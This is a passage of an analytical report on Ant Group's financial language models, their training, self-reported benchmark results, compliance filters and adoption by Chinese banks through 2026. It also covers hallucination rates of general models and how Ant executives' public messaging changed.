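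No Chinese or international outlet seems to have reported the speech in English. Liu's article for the financial news service Yicai covers only Robin Li. China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024), a round-up from 18 July, quotes the Ant vice president Xu Peng but doesn't mention Jing. Xu said that Ant's foundation model could now learn directly from sound, video and images as well as text, and called this the "right path to achieving artificial general intelligence". Readers of the English-language press therefore got an argument from Ant closer to Zhang Peng's than to Jing's. Xu's and Jing's arguments are compatible, since Ant was building both a general model and specialised agents.

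Even in Wenhui Daily, Xu and colleagues gave Jing only two sentences on 5 July. They gave more space to the Alipay assistant at his company's stand. The assistant took a reporter's spoken order for a latte, which was ready a minute later.

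## What Ant built and how reliable it has proved

Ant began working on language models for finance at the end of 2022, well before Jing's 2024 speech. It announced its first financial model in September 2023 and released a quite different one in July 2025. Most of the published evidence on how well these systems work comes from Ant.

### The financial model of 2023

Ant built the first model on a general-purpose model of its own. According to Ant Group, the training text included hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Chinese financial documents and more than a trillion tokens of general text. Ant then trained the model on over 600,000 instructions, or example tasks, from more than 300 real uses in the industry.

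Two assistants ran on the model. Zhixiaobao 2.0, for consumers, provided market analysis, portfolio reviews and suggestions for allocating money. Zhixiaozhu 1.0 helped investment advisers, service staff and claims specialists. Wang Xiaohang told the conference that Ant's financial business had "quickly switched to the LLM paradigm", according to the South China Morning Post. But both assistants were still in closed tests, and consumers could not use Zhixiaobao 2.0 until regulators approved it.

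Ant's evidence that the model worked came from Fin-Eval, a test Ant had written itself. Ant reported that the model beat general-purpose models in five areas: cognition, generation, domain knowledge, professional thinking and compliance. The test has 28 categories of task, and Ant named three in which its model beat the "industry average". The press release contains no Fin-Eval scores, so the size of the lead is unknown, and several rivals may have beaten Ant's model even where it was above average.

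A company can learn a lot from its own test, such as whether this month's version of its model explains insurance claims better than last month's. The test is much less useful for comparisons with rivals. If Ant's app has its own name for cancelling a policy, that name will have appeared thousands of times in the training data for Ant's model, and a rival model that can explain the cancellation rules correctly may still fail the question. The company also chooses the tasks and which results to announce. Ant did publish Fin-Eval, so outsiders could run it.

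The one accuracy figure in the press release is that Zhixiaobao 2.0 recognised what a customer wanted 95% of the time. This is only the first step in answering, since an assistant that correctly identifies a question about a fund's fee can still give the wrong fee.

### Maxiaocai and the trustworthy-application framework

At WAIC in July 2024, Ant showed an "AI Financial Butler", which combined financial knowledge bases with several cooperating agents. AntTech reports that it recognised financial intent with 95% accuracy, the same figure as for the earlier system. Either the newer system was no better at this than the old one, or Ant measured it on a different test.

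The butler was probably an early version of Maxiaocai, the "AI financial manager" that Ant launched at the Inclusion Conference that September. Ant Group (2024) states that the public had been testing it since early that year. Maxiaocai summarises company reports in pictures, explains financial terms and gives personalised investment advice. In August 2024 it had 70 million monthly users, 45% of them in cities below the third tier, where human advisers are presumably scarcer. More than 200 financial institutions and 15,000 writers and other content creators supplied the platform.

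These figures support Jing's old promise to serve ordinary people, but they measure reach, and Ant published no error rate for Maxiaocai.

Li Zhenhua, Gong Haiyun and Tang Weicheng (2024), of Ant's research institute, wrote in the journal 金融经济 that generative AI in finance still needed to become more controllable, expert and secure. They also pointed to shortages of computing power and training text.

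On 5 September 2024 Ant and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that had also worked with Ant on robustness testing, released a framework for addressing such problems. It covers finance, healthcare and other fields with strict requirements, and recommends technical safeguards for each stage of developing and using a model. AntTech's *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report* lists professionalism, controllability, authenticity and security as goals. These are broader than the concerns of Jing's speech two months earlier, which dealt almost entirely with accuracy. Wang Aihua, the institute's deputy chief engineer, called the framework an initial exploration.

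A bank can use a framework to decide what to check, but it also needs to know what result is good enough. In December 2025, the Zhongguancun fintech alliance, an industry body in Beijing, issued a standard with a very similar name, the *Reference Framework for Trustworthy Application of Large-scale Models in Finance*. It is a group standard, which Chinese companies adopt voluntarily.

Ant's public claims were bolder than Wang Aihua's. By December 2024, according to a project description in China Daily, Ant had "overcome" weak domain knowledge and poor complex reasoning. Ant's tests of its next model suggest that this claim was premature.

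### How Ant trained Agentar-Fin-R1

Ant Digital Technologies launched Agentar-Fin-R1 at WAIC on 28 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both start from Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, although Jing had said in 2023 that Ant would develop its own foundation models. KrASIA reports that Ant also released a financial model built on its own foundation model, Bailing, at the same time.

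The team first sorted financial work by setting, such as banking or insurance, and by type of task, such as working out what a customer wants. Software agents then used verified facts from financial institutions and regulators to write training examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. A second process rewrote existing questions to make them harder and more varied.

To catch bad examples, the team had several models answer the same question and measured how much they agreed. Another model checked the reasoning, and financial experts reviewed a sample. These checks should remove many random mistakes but are less good at removing shared ones. If every model makes the same mistake, such as stating that cancelling a policy returns all the premiums, they will agree on the wrong answer.

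Training gave more weight to the tasks the model found hard. For each type of task, the team calculated

weight = α(1 − p) + β × max(0, r − p) + γ

where p is the model's success rate over several attempts, r is the average success rate of other models, and α, β and γ are settings. Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 0.1. If the model solves 40% of loan questions and other models solve 70%, loan questions get a weight of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. If everyone solves 90% of deposit questions, those get 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. An error on a loan question then counts five times as much in training.

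In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the examples. The second stage added more examples of the tasks it still did badly, along with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the first stage raised the average score on five tests from 71.44 to 76.43, and the second raised it to 77.18. Most of the gain therefore came from good examples, which fits the view that specialist knowledge was the strongest part of Jing's argument.

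### Compliance safeguards

Zheng and colleagues removed harmful and non-compliant material from the training data, so the model had fewer bad examples to copy. They also tested the finished model on malicious requests, data leaks, money-laundering rules, investor protection and risk disclosure.

Huanqiu's *蚂蚁数科发布金融推理大模型* (2025) reports two other safeguards, both outside the model: a safety layer called Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), meant to suppress hallucinations and keep answers compliant, and a "regulatory fence" on the Agentar platform that automatically filters out non-compliant answers. Such a filter could easily stop a promise of guaranteed returns on a share fund. It would have much more trouble with the woman who asked about her insurance policy, because "you will receive 50,000 yuan" breaks no obvious rule, and only her contract shows that the correct figure is 44,000. Ant doesn't appear to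 have published how many bad answers the filter misses or how many good ones it blocks.

### What the scores show

Zheng and colleagues compared their models with general models and other companies' financial models on three tests. Outside researchers wrote FinEval 1.0, which tests Chinese financial knowledge and is separate from Ant's Fin-Eval. FinanceIQ comes from Du Xiaoman, one of Ant's competitors, and Ant wrote Finova. The scores are percentages.

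| Model | Type | FinEval 1.0 | FinanceIQ | Finova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Fin-R1-32B | Financial (Ant) | 87.70 | 86.79 | 69.93 |
| Agentar-Fin-R1-8B | Financial (Ant) | 85.09 | 84.24 | 63.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 84.93 | 83.98 | 61.28 |
| OpenAI o1 | General | 81.32 | 78.72 | 60.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 80.50 | 78.03 | 59.46 |
| Dianjin-R1-32B | Financial | 80.41 | 81.49 | 56.02 |

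These are good results. The 8-billion-parameter version narrowly beats DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and a bank can run the smaller model much more cheaply on its own computers. A good score on a competitor's test is also better evidence than one on a company's own test. But Ant ran all the tests itself, and outsiders can't easily check how thoroughly the team removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions.

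Finova has 1,350 questions, some of them from real customers. The set includes 868 questions on the skills an agent needs, 282 on complex reasoning and 200 on safety and compliance. One question asks whether a foreigner working in China can receive money from relatives abroad, and the model has to classify it as a request for information about foreign exchange. Agentar-Fin-R1-32B got 66.67% on questions of this type. Ant's assistants supposedly recognised intent 95% of the time in 2023 and 2024. The tests differ, so the new model isn't necessarily worse, but the gap shows that accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the questions.

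Agentar-Fin-R1-32B's best result for reliability is on a set of 100 questions about financial expression. In the published example, the model compares an answer about a fund's ranking with source documents and decides whether the answer leaves out important facts, misreports them, miscalculates or contradicts itself. It scored 69%, well ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 48%. But a bank can't rely on it alone to protect against hallucination, because it still failed on 31 of the 100 questions.

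Ant's model scored 87% on safety and compliance, while QwQ-32B, a general model, scored 85%, a difference of about four questions out of 200. Zheng and colleagues describe the 87% as far above every other model's score, which their own figures don't support. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 in complex reasoning, 56.33% to 54.96%, is also about four questions. An agent must choose the right tools for a task before it can move anyone's money, and Ant's model did so only 53.87% of the time.

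### Low use in core banking

Chinese banks mostly used AI for customer service, documents and other peripheral work. Cao Gang, who ran financial AI products at Ant Digital, told Huanqiu at the launch that banks used agents much less in their main business, including marketing, risk control and sales by client managers.

Cao gave several reasons. Reasoning models were new and their results uncertain, so many institutions only experimented with them outside their core business. Retail banking alone has more than ten major areas and hundreds of smaller ones, each with its own problems. The models were also expensive to train and run. He also said the industry still had to settle who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, the question missing from reports of Jing's 2024 speech.

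Caution makes sense in lending because a bad loan can lose far more than a good one earns. If a bank earns 2,000 yuan on a good loan and loses 60,000 on a bad one, one wrong approval cancels the profit from 30 good loans, whereas a clumsy meeting summary wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

Other statements from the same conference sound more optimistic. Wei Tao, the chairman of the privacy-technology company Ant Misuan, presented a framework that links models to fixed procedures. Economic Information Daily's *Exploring AI’s Deep Integration into Industry at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that the framework was in use throughout the financial risk-control process. KrASIA describes the industry as moving into credit approval. These reports are consistent with Cao's if a few advanced projects existed while most banks held back. Wei also said that reliability depends on combining engineering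 with intelligence, not on the model alone, which is close to Jing's view.

A survey from that September supports Cao. Zhang Xiaoyan and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Ant's research institute, found that institutional investors commonly used AI tools but had not integrated them deeply into their work. Over 40% of individual investors had started using such tools. They wanted the tools to be more practical, sympathetic and neutral, though neutrality is difficult for an app that also sells funds.

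By July 2026 Ant Digital claimed to serve every state-owned and joint-stock bank in China and more than 60% of local commercial banks, according to TMTPost's *蚂蚁数科发布“商业智能体超级工厂”* (2026). It also counted over 300 financial agents in use, up from the more than 100 that KrASIA reported a year earlier. Ant has clearly found buyers, but the figures don't show whether the problem Cao described has gone away, because a bank that uses one agent to sort its documents counts as a customer the same as a bank that lets agents approve loans.

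### Do specialised models still beat general ones?

Specialised training clearly helped in 2025. Agentar-Fin-R1-32B averaged 81.47 across the three financial tests, compared with 72.66 for Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. The comparison is fair because the two models are the same size and differ mainly in Ant's training.

A specialised model won't necessarily beat the best general one. Zheng and colleagues tested five financial models from other companies, and all five scored below DeepSeek-R1 on all three financial tests. Dianjin-R1-32B was no better on average than plain Qwen3-32B. New general models can also overtake a specialised one quickly. Without any special training in finance, Qwen3-32B averaged over six points more on the same tests than Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the previous generation, which averaged 66.30. Ant's training added just under nine points, and Ant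 would have to repeat it on each new generation to keep its lead.

There is little outside evidence. *RealFin* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions in which users leave things unsaid, includes results for Fin-R1, a 7-billion-parameter finance model from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Fin-R1 scored 73.14% on questions from the Chinese accountancy exam and 91.89% on those about economic law, where it beat several much larger models. Its overall score was close to that of Xuanyuan3-70B, a financial model ten times its size. Specialised training therefore seems to work well for written rules, which a small model can learn thoroughly. These results don't show that it helps as much with advice, where the difficulty is often noticing what the customer hasn't mentioned.

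No published test seems to compare Agentar-Fin-R1 with the leading general models of late 2026. The newest general model in Ant's comparison dates from May 2025, and general models have improved a lot since. Any model still needs access to current contracts and fees, but the case for a separate financial reasoning model is weaker than it was, at least where cost and privacy aren't the deciding factors.

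### Hallucination in late 2026

General models still present guesses as facts, but how often they do so now varies widely. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions in six fields. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the rates below shouldn't be compared with older ones.

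Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that always said it didn't know would score 0%. In October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon got 58% of the questions right, ten percentage points more than Argon, but it guessed more often when it didn't know. In November OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that ranking doesn't show how often it guessed.

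Readers can easily mistake the rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. The table estimates the results for 1,000 questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 assume that the firm's overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits its results for the two Gemini models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 |
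| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 650 | about 175 | about 175 |

Claude Opus 5.5 would be the best of these for a film quiz, but a company answering questions about money might well prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which gives about an eighth as many wrong answers and leaves half the questions for a human or a database. The results show that general training can teach a model to admit ignorance, though they don't cover Ant's models or measure the error rate of a financial assistant, which would normally have documents to consult. If the woman with the policy asks what she would get for it, "I need to see your contract" is a much better reply than a confident "50,000 yuan".

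### How Ant's message changed

After he stepped down as chief executive, Jing talked more about risk and regulators. On 14 November 2025 he spoke on a panel at the Singapore FinTech Festival. According to an account Ant Group (2025) supplied to the trade site Finance Magnates, he said of AI that "we cannot shy away from it" and that companies should pursue its benefits with the risks in mind. He expected AI to act as a finance chief for small businesses and a personal adviser for consumers.

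He emphasized regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out a product under supervision before a general release. He said Singapore's sandboxes gave Ant the clarity to use new technology responsibly and a chance to improve products before launch. In a later keynote, published in February 2026, he said sandboxes bring financial firms, technology companies and regulators together, train people who understand more than one field, and let regulators refine rules in a controlled setting, according to Peking University BiMBA.

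Sandboxes are better suited to risks that show up quickly. Ant's main examples from Singapore were tokenised money (digital tokens that represent deposits or other assets) and a model that forecasts currency and cash needs. A company can see within days whether a payment arrived or a forecast was right, but the harm from bad advice about a savings policy may take ten years to appear, long after the trial has ended.

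In the keynote Jing also divided commerce by agents into four stages. In the first, AI recommends and a person decides. In the second, AI acts alone within limits the person has set. In the third, a customer's agent coordinates several others. In the fourth, agents become part of everyday physical and digital life. The third stage resembles the "deep connection" of his 2024 speech, but he now suggested that agents might settle payments among themselves using blockchain, smart contracts and the digital yuan. A smart contract could hold the woman's money until both the insurer and the fund company had approved her switch, but it would not check whether switching was wise.

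Cyril Han, Jing's successor as chief executive, spoke at WAIC on 19 July 2026, mostly about companies' own operations. According to Yangtse Evening Post's *聚焦WAIC* (2026), he said that a general model trained on public knowledge may not understand how a particular business works, and that companies should let agents learn from experience in real processes. This would add practical experience to the professional textbooks that Jing had wanted to give models.

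Han was also more direct about organisation. He said that existing procedures pass information from person to person so that everyone does their own part well but nobody is responsible for the result. He proposed redesigning the work around agents and building a "trusted data base" that uses blockchain and encrypted computing to keep data genuine, traceable and secure. Ant Digital launched a package for this at the conference, with nearly 200 templates for digital specialists and a blockchain identity for each agent. Ann Cao's *AI work agents* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were pursuing the same corporate customers there.

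Traceable data would help a bank find the source of a wrong figure, but would not prevent the error. Learning from experience adds another difficulty because it keeps changing the model. If the bank tests an agent in January and the agent then learns from two months of sales calls, the January results no longer describe the agent talking to customers in March.
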